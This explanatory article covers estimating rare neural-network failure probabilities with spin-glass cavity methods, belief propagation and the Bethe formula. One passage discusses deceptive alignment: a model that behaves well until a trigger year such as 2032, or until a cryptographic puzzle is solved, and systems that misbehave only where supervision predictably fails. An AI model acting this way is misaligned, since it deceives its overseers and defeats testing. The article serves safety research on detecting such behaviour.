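# Spin-glass message passing as a way to estimate rare neural network failure probabilities

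## What is a rare failure probability, and why is it hard to measure?

A rare failure probability is the chance that a neural network, given a random input from a specified source, produces an output with a specified bad property, when such failures are too rare to show up in any practical number of trials. For example, a chatbot might give usable instructions for a weapon once in a billion conversations. Because failures are this rare, the obvious method of running the network on random inputs and waiting for one works badly.

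Statistical physicists have another way to estimate tiny fractions of very large sets. They study spin glasses, which are magnetic materials with conflicting interactions between atoms. Their cavity method and its algorithmic counterpart, belief propagation, estimate how many configurations of a large system satisfy a set of constraints without listing them. A network's failure probability is a similar count, expressed as the share of all inputs on which the network fails. Nobody appears to have published a cavity or belief-propagation estimate of a trained network's rare harmful outputs. The evidence for the idea comes from random constraint problems, single layers, random networks, and related methods applied to trained networks.

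### The quantity

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the task low probability estimation and define it with three ingredients. A model M turns inputs into outputs. A distribution D fixes how likely each input is. A yes-or-no test C returns 1 if an output has the bad property and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is then

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

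and the task is to estimate p efficiently even when random sampling would miss it.

The definition also covers language models that choose their words partly at random, as most do. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton points out that one can treat the random bits as part of the input. The test C can itself be a network. For example, Wu and Hilton suggest formalising "M writes buggy code" as the event that a second language model, given the code, outputs that it contains a bug.

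The definition leaves open whether D and C are the right ones. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, gives the example of an AI engineering assistant and a detector for any suggestion that would cause large-scale harm, and acknowledges that nobody knows how to build a reliable enough detector. The choice of D matters as much. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate failure probabilities over artificially generated prompts and warn readers to treat the results as controlled reference measures, not as rates to expect in deployment.

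### Why random sampling fails

Monte Carlo sampling draws N random inputs, runs the network on each and reports the fraction that fail. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, give the standard error analysis. Each run is a coin flip with variance p(1−p), so the average of N runs has variance p(1−p)/N. The error that matters for a small probability is the error relative to p itself, which is

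√((1−p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np).

Estimating p to within a relative error δ therefore takes about N = 1/(pδ²) samples. For p = 10⁻⁹ and an error of 10%, that is 10⁹ × 100 = 10¹¹ samples, which would take a little over three years at a thousand samples per second.

| Failure probability p | Samples for 10% relative error | Chance that a million samples contain no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁵ | practically zero |
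| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 37% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ | 99.9% |
| 10⁻¹² | 10¹⁴ | 99.9999% |

If the number of samples N is far smaller than 1/p, the estimate is usually exactly zero, because the chance of seeing no failure is about exp(−Np). As Wu and Hilton note, an estimate of zero doesn't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. But N samples without a failure do rule out, with 95% confidence, any p above roughly 3/N. If a failure does turn up in so few samples, the estimate is much too high. For example, one failure in 10⁸ samples gives an estimate of 10⁻⁸, which is ten times too high if p is 10⁻⁹.

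Beck and Zuev observe that the accuracy of sampling does not depend on the number of input dimensions or the shape of the failing region. Variance-reduction methods try to keep this advantage while using fewer samples. According to *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risk, these methods aim in favourable settings for a sample size that grows only with the logarithm of 1/p.

Importance sampling, the best known of these methods, draws inputs from a different distribution in which failures are more common, and weights each failure by the ratio of its true probability to its probability under the new distribution. The ideal choice is D restricted to the failing inputs. A single draw from it would give p exactly, but writing it down requires already knowing p. Practical versions approximate this distribution, which they can do only if they find failures.

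### Why such small numbers matter

The most obvious reason rare failures matter is that people query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, a million queries a day yield one harmful output a day on average, while a test set of ten thousand prompts has about a 1% chance of containing even one such failure.

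Angell and colleagues also measured how many failures go unseen when each prompt is tried only once. They put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests when it gave one answer to each, choosing the most likely word at each step. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The result covers only part of the problem, because the prompts were fixed and only the choice of words was random, but small samples can also miss rare failures when the prompts vary.

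Inputs also change between testing and use. Wu and Hilton give this as a main motivation: an event that almost never happens under the test distribution D can become common once users, some of them hostile, supply the inputs. If the new distribution makes no input more than K times as likely as D did, the failure probability grows at most K-fold. A network with p = 10⁻⁹ will fail at most one time in a thousand for any shift with K up to a million, but if testers know only that p is below 10⁻⁴, they can guarantee that rate only for K up to 10. When a shift favours inputs that D almost never produces, K is enormous and the bound is useless. A member of Hilton's audience raised roughly this objection, and Hilton replied that adversarial training, in which developers search for bad inputs and train on them, has the same difficulty because someone has to think of plausible situations to test.

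Alignment researchers worry most about a model that behaves well in testing because it recognises the test, which they call deceptive alignment. Hilton's example is a model that silently checks, on every input, whether the year is 2032 yet, and behaves normally until it is. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they feed it, but a capable model might notice that other details do not fit. Hilton proposes randomising those details, such as the name of the president, so that some combination in the distribution would convince the model. An estimator that can measure very small probabilities could then detect the danger, even if the testers do not know which combination it is. The Alignment Research Center adds that the estimate need not be accurate, because a model that sometimes chooses to do harm should fail far more often than one that could only do harm by accident. It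 also says this approach would miss a model waiting for an input that the testers cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model expects someone to solve later.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists low probability estimation in the research agenda of its Alignment Project. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* argues that systems trying to subvert human supervision may misbehave only in the very rare cases where supervision will predictably fail, and that ordinary benchmarks are too small to catch these cases. AISI invites new methods for Wu and Hilton's benchmarks, and asks whether their results could be extended to construct contexts in which a model would behave maliciously.

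### Why finding failures is not enough

Developers already search for bad inputs, a practice called red teaming. A successful search proves that p is above zero and gives developers an example to fix, but it doesn't measure p. Eshra and colleagues argue that automated red teaming shifts its sampling towards prompts that work, so its samples no longer represent any independently chosen input distribution. If a team finds ten jailbreaks in a week, the model may be fragile or the team may be skilled.

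An unsuccessful search is even harder to interpret. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that scrambles any input into 256 bits, and finding an input that produces one particular output is computationally infeasible. But we can easily estimate the probability of that output by reasoning about how the function works. If we treat the function as random, the probability is 2⁻²⁵⁶.

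The Alignment Research Center sketches how similar reasoning might apply to a network. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 particular directions at once, and suppose one can identify the internal feature responsible for each direction and find that each feature is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the failure probability is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. But if the same inputs tend to activate all 20 features, the true probability could be as high as 1/100.

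### Failure probability as a count

Suppose an input consists of n bits and D makes all 2ⁿ inputs equally likely. Let Z be the number of inputs on which the network's output is bad. Then

p = Z / 2ⁿ.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) studies this count for trained networks and calls the ratio the violation rate. In the paper's toy example, a network takes two numbers between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01, and should never give a negative output. It gives one on 8,951 of the 10,201 possible inputs, a violation rate of 87.7%. The paper's exact algorithm repeatedly halves the input region and uses a formal verification tool to check whether each piece contains any unsafe inputs and any safe ones. It stops dividing a piece once that piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe.

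The computation needed for an exact count grows so fast that even moderately large networks are out of reach. Marzari and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. Estimating the count with a guaranteed relative accuracy is also hard, because the estimate would have to be zero exactly when no bad input exists, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. These are worst-case results, so a method could still do well on many networks and fail on some.

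Puzzles of this kind are called constraint problems. The Alignment Research Center uses a small one with five true-or-false variables and three clauses, all of which must hold:

- x₁ or not-x₃ or x₄
- not-x₂ or x₃ or not-x₅
- x₂ or not-x₄ or x₅

Each clause fails for 4 of the 32 assignments. No assignment breaks two clauses at once, because breaking any two would require opposite values of some variable, so 12 assignments fail and 20 succeed. Here Z = 20, and a random assignment succeeds with probability 20/32 = 0.625. Treating the clauses as independent gives (7/8)³ ≈ 0.67, which is close but too high, because the clauses share variables.

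A network can be written as a constraint problem in the same way. The variables are the input bits and the value of every neuron. Each neuron has one constraint, which requires its value to match what its weights and incoming values produce. A final constraint requires a bad output. Each input fixes all the neuron values, so the number of configurations that satisfy every constraint equals the number of bad inputs.

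Physicists call such a sum over allowed configurations a partition function. When D is not uniform, the sum weights each configuration by the probability of its input, and Z then equals p. For real-valued inputs, an integral replaces the sum.

Z is usually enormous even when failures are rare. With 100 input bits and p = 10⁻⁹, it is about 1.3 × 10²¹. Physicists therefore work with the free entropy φ, which is the logarithm of Z divided by the number of variables. If we count only the n input bits as variables, then ln p = n(φ − ln 2). In this example φ is about 0.486, while a network that fails on every input has φ = ln 2, or about 0.693.

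The factor n in that formula magnifies errors in φ. An error of 0.01 in φ changes the estimate of p by a factor of about 2.7 when n is 100, and by a factor of about 10⁴³ when n is 10,000. At n = 10,000, φ differs by only about 0.002 between certain failure and a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. A method can therefore be excellent by a physicist's standard, with the right free entropy per variable in the limit of large systems, and still give a badly wrong estimate of a rare failure probability.

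### Spin glasses, and two kinds of average

The simplest model of a spin glass has N spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Every interacting pair has a coupling, a fixed random number that is positive if it favors equal spins and negative if it favors opposite ones. The partition function sums a weight over all 2^N arrangements, and the weight is larger for arrangements that satisfy more of the couplings. Often no arrangement satisfies them all. For example, if the couplings favor A equal to B, B equal to C, and A opposite to C, at least one must go unsatisfied. This conflict is called frustration, and it arises on any loop where the product of the couplings is negative. Castellani and Cavagna, in *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians*, describe it as the main source of the many long-lived states in disordered systems.

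The couplings are random but stay fixed while the spins fluctuate, which physicists call quenched disorder. Similarly, a trained network's weights stay fixed while its inputs vary. But physicists usually want a theory of spin glasses in general, not of one sample, so they average over the couplings. The result depends on whether they average log Z (the quenched average) or average Z and then take the logarithm (the annealed average).

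Suppose there are 1,000 networks that take 40-bit inputs, so there are about 1.1 × 10¹² possible inputs. Of these networks, 999 fail on 1,000 inputs each, so p ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the last fails on a billion. The average of Z, the number of failing inputs, is 1,000,999, nearly all of it due to the last network. The annealed estimate of p is therefore about 9 × 10⁻⁷, which is about a thousand times too high for the 999 networks and a thousand times too low for the last one. Averaging the base-10 logarithms of Z instead gives (999 × 3 + 9)/1000 = 3.006, or a count of about 1,014. This quenched average is close to the true count for the 999 networks but about a million times too low for the last one.

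The gap persists as systems grow. The review *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) gives an example in which Z equals e^(−N) with probability 1/N and e^(−2N) otherwise. As N grows, the e^(−N) case becomes rarer but still dominates the average of Z. The logarithm of Z per variable is −2 for almost every system, but the annealed calculation gives −1. The lecture notes *Statistical Physics* (2013) explain that the annealed average is never smaller than the quenched one, although the two sometimes coincide at high temperatures.

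Annealed averages remain popular because they are easy to compute. For random formulas built from three-variable clauses like those above, the average share of satisfying assignments is exactly (7/8)^C, where C is now the number of clauses. This is the same as the earlier independence estimate, and it is correct for the average over formulas but may be far off for any one formula.

An auditor wants to know how often one particular network fails, much as someone might ask about one particular formula. *Mean field theory of spin glasses* (2010) notes that some applications, mainly in computer science, require the properties of particular rare samples, which averages do not provide. Even for random networks, the quenched average may be too coarse. *The number of random 2-SAT solutions is asymptotically log-normal* (2024) proves that, for random formulas with two variables per clause, log Z varies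 between formulas by an amount of order √n. Divided by n, this variation vanishes as the formulas grow, but in Z itself it is a factor exponential in √n. The same paper notes that log Z varies only by a bounded amount in numerous other random constraint problems, so how much this matters depends on the problem.

Trained networks are harder still, because their weights are not random. The Alignment Research Center expects that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate of its chance of catastrophic behaviour, since training may have selected the structure that makes failure likely. A useful estimate therefore has to start from the actual weights. Physicists made a similar shift late, from averaging over disorder to running the cavity equations on a single given problem. *Statistical physics of inference* describes this as a major change of outlook that produced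 new algorithms.

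## How do belief propagation and the cavity method count solutions?

Belief propagation replaces one enormous sum over all configurations with many small sums, one around each variable and constraint. Part of the puzzle from the previous section shows how. Keep its five true-or-false variables, but only two of its clauses:

- A: x₁ or not-x₃ or x₄
- B: not-x₂ or x₃ or not-x₅

The clauses share only x₃, so we can count solutions by fixing x₃ first. If x₃ is false, A holds for all 4 settings of x₁ and x₄. B needs x₂ or x₅ to be false, which allows 3 of their 4 settings, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 solutions. If x₃ is true, the two counts swap and there are 12 more, so Z = 24. Treating the clauses as independent would give 32 × (7/8)² = 24.5.

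### The two message equations

A factor graph has a node for each variable, a node for each constraint, and an edge between each constraint and every variable in it. The factor graph of A and B is a tree, meaning it has no loops, so cutting any edge splits it in two.

Cut the edge between a variable i and a constraint a. Let V(i→a, x) be the number of ways to fill in the piece containing i, with i set to x, so that every constraint in that piece holds. Let C(a→i, x) be the number of ways to fill in the other piece, so that a and every other constraint there hold when i equals x. These counts build on one another:

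V(i→a, x) = the product of C(b→i, x) over all of i's constraints b except a

C(a→i, x) = the sum, over all values of a's other variables j, of w_a × the product of the V(j→a, x_j)

Here w_a is 1 if the values satisfy constraint a and 0 otherwise. Other non-negative weights work too, such as the input probabilities that enter Z when D is not uniform.

Belief propagation uses the same two equations, but rescales the numbers on each edge so that they add up to 1. The rescaled numbers, v(i→a, x) and c(a→i, x), are the messages. Braunstein and Semerjian (2022), in *The cavity method*, explain what each one means on a tree:

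- v(i→a, x) is the probability that i equals x in a random solution of the problem without constraint a.
- c(a→i, x) is the probability that i equals x if a is the only constraint left on i.

In the example, C(A→x₃) is 4 for false and 3 for true, so the message c(A→x₃) is (4/7, 3/7). The message v(x₃→B) is the same, since A is the only other constraint on x₃. Without B, the problem has 28 solutions, and x₃ is false in 16 of them, which matches the message's 4/7.

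The message from i to a leaves out the message from a to i, because otherwise a's own effect on i would return to a and be counted twice. To find how often i takes each value in the full problem, we multiply all the messages from constraints to i and rescale. For x₃, the product is 4/7 × 3/7 for both values, so x₃ is true in half the solutions.

On a tree, the calculation starts at the outermost nodes, where a variable with only one constraint sends the uniform message (1/2, 1/2). It sweeps inwards and then back out, computing each message once, so the work grows with the number of edges rather than with 2ⁿ. However, a constraint on k binary variables requires a sum over 2^(k−1) settings for each value of a message. This sum is easy for a three-variable clause but infeasible for a neuron with a thousand inputs, unless one uses a simplified version of the method for dense systems. *Sparse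 Representations, Inference and Learning* (Lauditi, Troiani and Mézard, 2023) derives one such version.

A graph with loops has no outermost place to start, so the usual method is to begin with arbitrary messages, often uniform ones, and apply the equations repeatedly until the messages stop changing, which is called a fixed point. The process is not guaranteed to reach a fixed point, and the messages there may not be the right probabilities. According to *Statistical physics of linear and bilinear inference problems* (2016), though, it often converges and gives correct results on graphs with loops.

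### From messages to a count

Rescaling throws away the raw counts, so we need a way to recover Z. The Bethe formula does this with three kinds of local sum:

- Z_a, for each constraint: the sum over its variables' values of w_a × the product of the v(i→a, x_i)
- Z_i, for each variable: the sum over x of the product of the c(a→i, x)
- Z_ia, for each edge: the sum over x of v(i→a, x) × c(a→i, x)

The estimate is then

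ln Z ≈ Σ ln Z_a + Σ ln Z_i − Σ ln Z_ia,

with the sums running over constraints, variables and edges.

The constraint term for a is the probability that a holds when its variables take values according to the messages they send it. On a tree, this equals the fraction of solutions to the rest of the problem that also satisfy a. In the example, A fails only if x₁ is false, x₃ is true and x₄ is false. The messages give these events probabilities 1/2, 4/7 and 1/2, so Z_A = 1 − 1/7 = 6/7. Adding A does reduce the number of solutions by this factor, from 28 to 24.

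To see why the whole formula is exact on a tree, go back to the raw counts, and write V(i→a) and C(a→i) for their totals over both values of x. We can compute Z at any variable, constraint or edge:

- Z = Z_i × the product of C(a→i) over i's constraints
- Z = Z_a × the product of V(i→a) over a's variables
- Z = Z_ia × V(i→a) × C(a→i)

Multiplying the expressions for all the variables and constraints, then dividing by the expressions for all the edges, cancels every V(i→a) and C(a→i), because each appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. The right side is then the product of the Z_i and Z_a divided by the product of the Z_ia, which is the Bethe estimate. The left side is Z raised to the power of the number of nodes minus the number of edges. A tree has one more node than edges, so this power is 1 and the left side is Z.

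In the two-clause example, each constraint term is 6/7. The variable term is 24/49 for x₃ and 1 for the other four variables. The edge term is 24/49 for each of x₃'s two edges and 1/2 for the other four edges. The estimate is

Z = (6/7)² × (24/49) ÷ [(24/49)² × (1/2)⁴] = 24,

which is the true count.

*New Understanding of the Bethe Approximation and the Replica Method* (2013) gives another algorithm for computing Z on a tree. It repeatedly merges an outer constraint into its neighbour until only one constraint is left, whose sum equals Z. Messages still make sense on a graph with loops, where this algorithm would get stuck.

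Small errors in the messages also have little effect on the Bethe estimate of ln Z near a fixed point. *Gibbs Measures and Phase Transitions on Sparse Random Graphs* (2009) proves, for constraints on pairs of variables, that every fixed point is a stationary point of the estimate, so small changes in the messages have no first-order effect. If the messages are off by about 1% from a fixed point, the resulting error in ln Z is of order 0.01² per edge. This limits only the error from incomplete convergence, and errors caused by loops remain even at the fixed point.

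### Shared inputs: an AND circuit

Small circuits show what belief propagation adds to simpler estimates. *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, an earlier paper from the Alignment Research Center, describes about the simplest estimate possible. The paper (2022) gives each input bit a probability of 1/2 of being 1, then works forward one gate at a time, treating the two inputs to every gate as independent. Consider the circuit

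(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃).

Each inner gate outputs 1 with probability 1/4, so the estimate for the whole circuit is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But the circuit outputs 1 only when all three inputs are 1, which has probability 1/8. The estimate is half the true value because both inner gates use x₂.

For belief propagation, we write the event as two constraints: G requires x₁ = x₂ = 1, and H requires x₂ = x₃ = 1. The factor graph is the chain x₁–G–x₂–H–x₃, which is a tree. The calculation goes as follows:

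1. x₁ and x₃ have no other constraints, so each sends the uniform message (1/2, 1/2).
2. G can hold only if x₂ is 1, so its message to x₂ puts probability 1 on the value 1. H's message to x₂ does the same.
3. x₂ passes G's message on to H and H's message on to G. H therefore holds with probability 1 × 1/2, so Z_H = 1/2, and similarly Z_G = 1/2.
4. All three variable terms are 1. The edge terms are 1/2 for x₁ and x₃, and 1 for both edges of x₂.

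The Bethe estimate is (1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2) = 1 solution out of 8 inputs, so p = 1/8, which is correct. If G holds, x₂ must be 1, which raises the probability of H from 1/4 to 1/2. The gate-by-gate estimate doesn't account for this because it only works forwards from the inputs.

This example makes belief propagation look slightly better than it is, because it leaves out the gate outputs. If we give each of the two inner gates its own variable, as the previous section did for every neuron, the graph acquires a loop that runs from x₂ through one inner gate to the final AND and back through the other. Belief propagation still gives exactly 1, because requiring the circuit to output 1 fixes both inner gates at 1, and a fixed variable cannot carry a correlation around a loop. If we instead count the inputs on which the circuit outputs 0, the inner gates are no longer fixed, and the fixed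 point gives 7.53 solutions instead of the correct 7. The two estimates add up to 8.53, although there are only 8 inputs.

The independence estimate can be off by much more than a factor of two in larger circuits, and it can be too high or too low. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* gives an example of a three-input circuit in which two correlated gates raise the estimate to 30/64, when the true probability is 2/8. *Competing with sampling*, a progress report also from ARC, lists the reuse of inputs as one reason a naive estimate of a circuit's average output could be wrong.

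### Loops: two triangles

Belief propagation can fail seriously on as few as three binary variables, with a constraint between each pair. If the two variables in each pair must be equal, the only solutions are 000 and 111, so Z = 2.

Uniform messages are a fixed point. If x₂ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so is any variable that must equal it. With uniform messages, each constraint holds with probability 1/2, so each of the three constraint terms is 1/2. Each variable term is 1/2 × 1/2 added over two values, which is also 1/2. The same goes for each of the six edge terms. The Bethe estimate is

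Z = (1/2)³ × (1/2)³ ÷ (1/2)⁶ = 1.

Belief propagation therefore counts only half the solutions. If we drop the constraint between x₁ and x₃, the graph becomes a tree and the formula correctly gives 2. Putting the constraint back should not change the count, since x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = x₃ already make x₁ equal x₃. But the formula multiplies by another 1/2, as if x₁ and x₃ were unrelated. The probabilities for single variables are still correct, because each variable is 1 in exactly half the solutions, so checking them would not reveal that the count is wrong.

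Now suppose that each pair must differ. With only two values, at least two of the three variables must match, so Z = 0. The same frustration arises in a spin glass. Uniform messages are again a fixed point, and every term in the Bethe formula is again 1/2, so the estimate is still 1. If these constraints described the failures of a network with three input bits, belief propagation would estimate a failure probability of 1/8 when the true probability is 0.

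The one warning sign in the second triangle is that the messages keep oscillating if they start slightly away from uniform. Each constraint swaps the probabilities of 0 and 1, so after three swaps around the triangle the messages return reversed. An auditor who starts from uniform messages, as is common, would never see this.

Most loops cause smaller errors than these. If we restore the third clause of the original puzzle, "x₂ or not-x₄ or x₅", the factor graph has several short loops and the true count is 20. Belief propagation converges to about 19.0, which is 5% too low. The independence estimate is 21.4, which is 7% too high.

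### Why large random problems are easier

A method that fails on a triangle can still work on a problem with a million variables, because loops in large random problems are usually long, and a long loop often matters much less than a short one.

A ring of L binary variables with softened constraints shows how much length matters. Each neighbouring pair has weight (1+t)/2 if its two variables are equal and (1−t)/2 if they are not, so they must be equal at t = 1 and have no preference at t = 0. The true partition function is 1 + t^L, while belief propagation gives 1 for every L and t.

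| Ring length L | True Z at t = 1 | True Z at t = 0.9 | True Z at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.73 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.35 | 1.001 |
| 30 | 2 | 1.04 | 1.000000001 |

The error t^L is the correlation that remains after one full loop around the ring. It shrinks exponentially with the ring's length unless neighboring variables must be strictly equal, in which case t = 1 and the error is the same at every length.

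The cavity argument applies this reasoning to a whole random problem. We remove one variable i and all its constraints, leaving a cavity, and ask how its former neighbours behave. Before the removal, they may be strongly correlated because i connects them. For example, in a chain with constraints x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = x₃, the variables x₁ and x₃ always agree, but they become independent once we remove x₂ and its constraints.

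In a random problem, the former neighbours may still be connected, but usually only through long paths. In a problem with a million variables and a million constraints, each on three variables chosen at random, a typical variable appears in three constraints and has six neighbours. The chance that any two of those neighbours share another constraint is only about one in ten thousand. Braunstein and Semerjian state the general result that the probability that everything within a fixed distance of a random variable forms a tree approaches 1 as the problem grows.

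*Gibbs Measures and Phase Transitions on Sparse Random Graphs* expresses the joint distribution of i's former neighbours as the product of their separate distributions plus an error. The belief-propagation equations come from approximating this error as zero. On a tree it is exactly zero. On a random graph it should be small if the loops are long and correlations fade along them. Long loops alone are not enough, as the t = 1 column of the table shows. When there are too many constraints, correlations can persist across the whole system, and the solutions may split into clusters that need a more elaborate method.

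### One problem or a whole family

Zdeborová's *Overview of message passing algorithms and their use in statistical physics* describes message passing both as an algorithm for a given instance of a problem and as a tool for analysing a class of problems. The same equations can be used for both.

To study one instance, we build its factor graph, update the messages until they converge, and put them into the Bethe formula. This gives an estimate of log Z for that instance, which is what an auditor needs.

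To study a random family, physicists ask how the messages are distributed across a typical large member of the family. No particular factor graph is involved. They usually find this distribution numerically, with a procedure called population dynamics:

1. Fill one pool with, say, 100,000 variable messages and another with as many constraint messages. Their starting values can be arbitrary.
2. Draw a number d at random from the distribution of how many other constraints a variable has. Pick d messages at random from the constraint pool, combine them with the variable equation, and put the result in place of a random member of the variable pool.
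3. Pick k−1 messages at random from the variable pool, where k is the number of variables per constraint. Combine them with the constraint equation and a randomly drawn constraint, and put the result in place of a random member of the constraint pool.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the statistics of both pools stop changing.

The pools then give the average terms in the Bethe formula. With α constraints per variable, there are αk edges per variable, so the free entropy is

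φ = E[ln Z_i] + α E[ln Z_a] − αk E[ln Z_ia],

where E is an average over messages drawn from the pools. This is an estimate of the quenched average. Drawing the messages independently builds the cavity assumption directly into the calculation.

Sometimes the pool is unnecessary. Consider a large random graph in which every node has exactly three neighbours. Each node is a variable that can be 0 or 1, and no two neighbours may both be 1. Every node's surroundings look the same, so all the messages can be equal. Let q be the probability that a node is 1 when we ignore one of its three constraints. Each of the other two constraints allows the node to be 1 only if the neighbour is 0, which has probability 1−q. Therefore

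q = (1−q)² / (1 + (1−q)²),

which gives q ≈ 0.318. Putting this into the Bethe formula gives φ ≈ 0.435, or about 1.546ⁿ solutions.

At n = 100, solving one equation in one unknown gives an estimate of about 6 × 10⁻¹² for the share of all assignments that satisfy the constraints. Monte Carlo sampling would need more than 10¹³ samples to measure this share to within 10%. Treating the constraints as independent gives an estimate that is far too low. The graph has 150 constraints that each hold with probability 3/4, and (3/4)¹⁵⁰ is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

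But the estimate can be wrong if the graph is not random. Belief propagation gives the same q, and so the same estimate, on any graph with three neighbours per node. Suppose the 100 nodes form 25 separate groups of four, with every node in a group linked to the other three. Each group has 5 solutions, because at most one of its nodes can be 1. The true share is 5²⁵/2¹⁰⁰, or about 2.3 × 10⁻¹³, so the estimate is about 27 times too high, even though the free entropy is off by only 0.033.

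### Several inventions of the same equations

Researchers in at least three fields found these equations separately. According to *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning* (Montanari, 2026), the physicists Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls developed the approximation in the mid-1930s, and physicists used it to study spin models on trees with non-random couplings. In the early 1960s, Robert Gallager introduced a version for decoding messages sent over noisy channels. His codes add parity checks, which each require a small group of bits to contain an even number of 1s. The decoder passes probabilities between bits and checks to work out which bits the noise has flipped. Judea Pearl rediscovered the algorithm in the 1980s for reasoning under uncertainty in artificial intelligence, and named it belief propagation.

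The cavity method also dates from the 1980s, when Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Miguel Virasoro were studying the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, a spin glass in which every spin interacts with every other. Parisi had already solved the model with the replica method, which involves n × n matrices in the limit where n goes to zero. Braunstein and Semerjian call this step questionable, although mathematicians later confirmed the method's predictions. The cavity method reached the same answer by comparing the full system with one that has a spin removed. In its simplest form it has the same equations as belief propagation, but the physicists did not know about that algorithm.

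According to Montanari, these lines of work came together between about 2000 and 2005, as physicists began to use their equations as algorithms for individual problems. An early success was survey propagation, which extended the approach to problems with clustered solutions and solved large random satisfiability problems.

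## How accurate are the counts?

An estimate of Z can be accurate in at least three senses, and belief propagation often succeeds in one sense while failing in another.

### Three standards

Physicists usually ask for the right exponent, meaning that the error in ln Z, divided by n, tends to zero as the problem grows. Because the free entropy is multiplied by n and then exponentiated, an error of 0.01 per variable at n = 1,000 changes the estimated probability by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A true failure probability of 10⁻⁹ could come out as 2 × 10⁻⁵ or as 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

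Such a large factor comes from small errors that multiply. A random solution matches any given solution with probability 1/Z, which is the product of 1,000 conditional probabilities, one for each variable given the values of the earlier ones. If each of these is 1% too high, the product is too high by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and the estimate of Z is too low by the same factor.

An auditor needs something closer to a constant-factor estimate, which stays within a fixed factor of Z, such as 2 or 10, however large the problem is. Computer scientists often set a stricter requirement, that the relative error be below any chosen ε.

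The third standard is a small squared error, (estimate − p)², averaged over random problems. It suits comparisons with sampling, but it is easy to meet when p is tiny. If p is 10⁻⁹, a million random samples give an expected squared error of about 10⁻¹⁵. Always answering zero gives the auditor no information about p, yet its squared error is 10⁻¹⁸, a thousand times smaller.

### Where the exponent is right

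The Bethe estimate is exact on trees, so it meets all three standards there. On graphs with loops, proofs usually need correlations to fade with distance. A strong version of this condition is called Gibbs uniqueness. It is defined on a random tree that has a variable at its root and resembles that variable's surroundings in the real problem. An adversary fixes all the variables at a given distance from the root to any allowed values. The condition holds if the adversary's influence on the root vanishes, on average over trees, as the distance grows. Influence that returns to a variable along a long loop then has almost no effect.

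*The random k-SAT Gibbs uniqueness threshold revisited* (Chatterjee, Coja-Oghlan and colleagues, 2025) proves that for random formulas with k variables per clause, for every k of at least 3, (ln Z)/n converges to the Bethe value wherever Gibbs uniqueness holds. An earlier theorem by Montanari and Shah applied to the number of assignments that satisfy all but a vanishing fraction of the clauses, which for an auditor would be like counting near-failures along with failures.

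Nobody knows exactly how far Gibbs uniqueness extends for k ≥ 3, but Chatterjee and colleagues prove that it holds at least up to the densities in the third column below. Density here means the average number of clauses containing each variable.

| Variables per clause | Density at which large loops appear | Bethe exponent proved up to | Predicted density at which solutions vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
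| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.34 | 12.80 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.25 | 39.72 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.26 | 105.59 |

For two-variable clauses, the proof covers the whole range in which solutions usually exist. For three-variable clauses, it covers about a tenth of the range, and the method cannot work above a density of about 4.91, because Gibbs uniqueness fails there.

The count can be wrong even when the exponent is right. One reason is that ln Z varies by order √n between random 2-SAT formulas. At n = 1,000, a difference of only √n/3 in ln Z changes the count by a factor of more than e¹⁰. In many other random problems, ln Z varies much less. *The number of random 2-SAT solutions is asymptotically log-normal* attributes the difference to symmetry, noting that swapping colours preserves the solutions of a colouring problem, while swapping true and false does not generally preserve those of a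 2-SAT formula. For some random integer programs, *Satisfiability and freezing in random integer programs* (2026) proves that Z divided by its average converges to a log-normal distribution that does not widen as n grows. For those programs, even the annealed average is therefore usually right up to a constant factor.

Mathematicians have also confirmed cavity predictions of a related quantity, the satisfiability threshold. This is the number of clauses per variable, α, above which a large random formula almost never has a solution. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) explains the recent proof that such a threshold exists for every k ≥ 3, which Carenini found first and OpenAI's internal model found shortly afterwards by another route. The proof does not give the threshold's value, but Ding, Sly and Sun had already proved that it matches the cavity prediction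 when k is large enough.

For k = 3, the cavity prediction for the satisfiability threshold is about 4.267. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026) proves that the threshold is at most 4.268, and the best lower bound it cites is 3.52. The annealed average gives a weaker upper bound of 5.19. At α = 4.5 and n = 1,000, the average number of solutions is about 10⁴⁰, although almost every large formula at this density has none.

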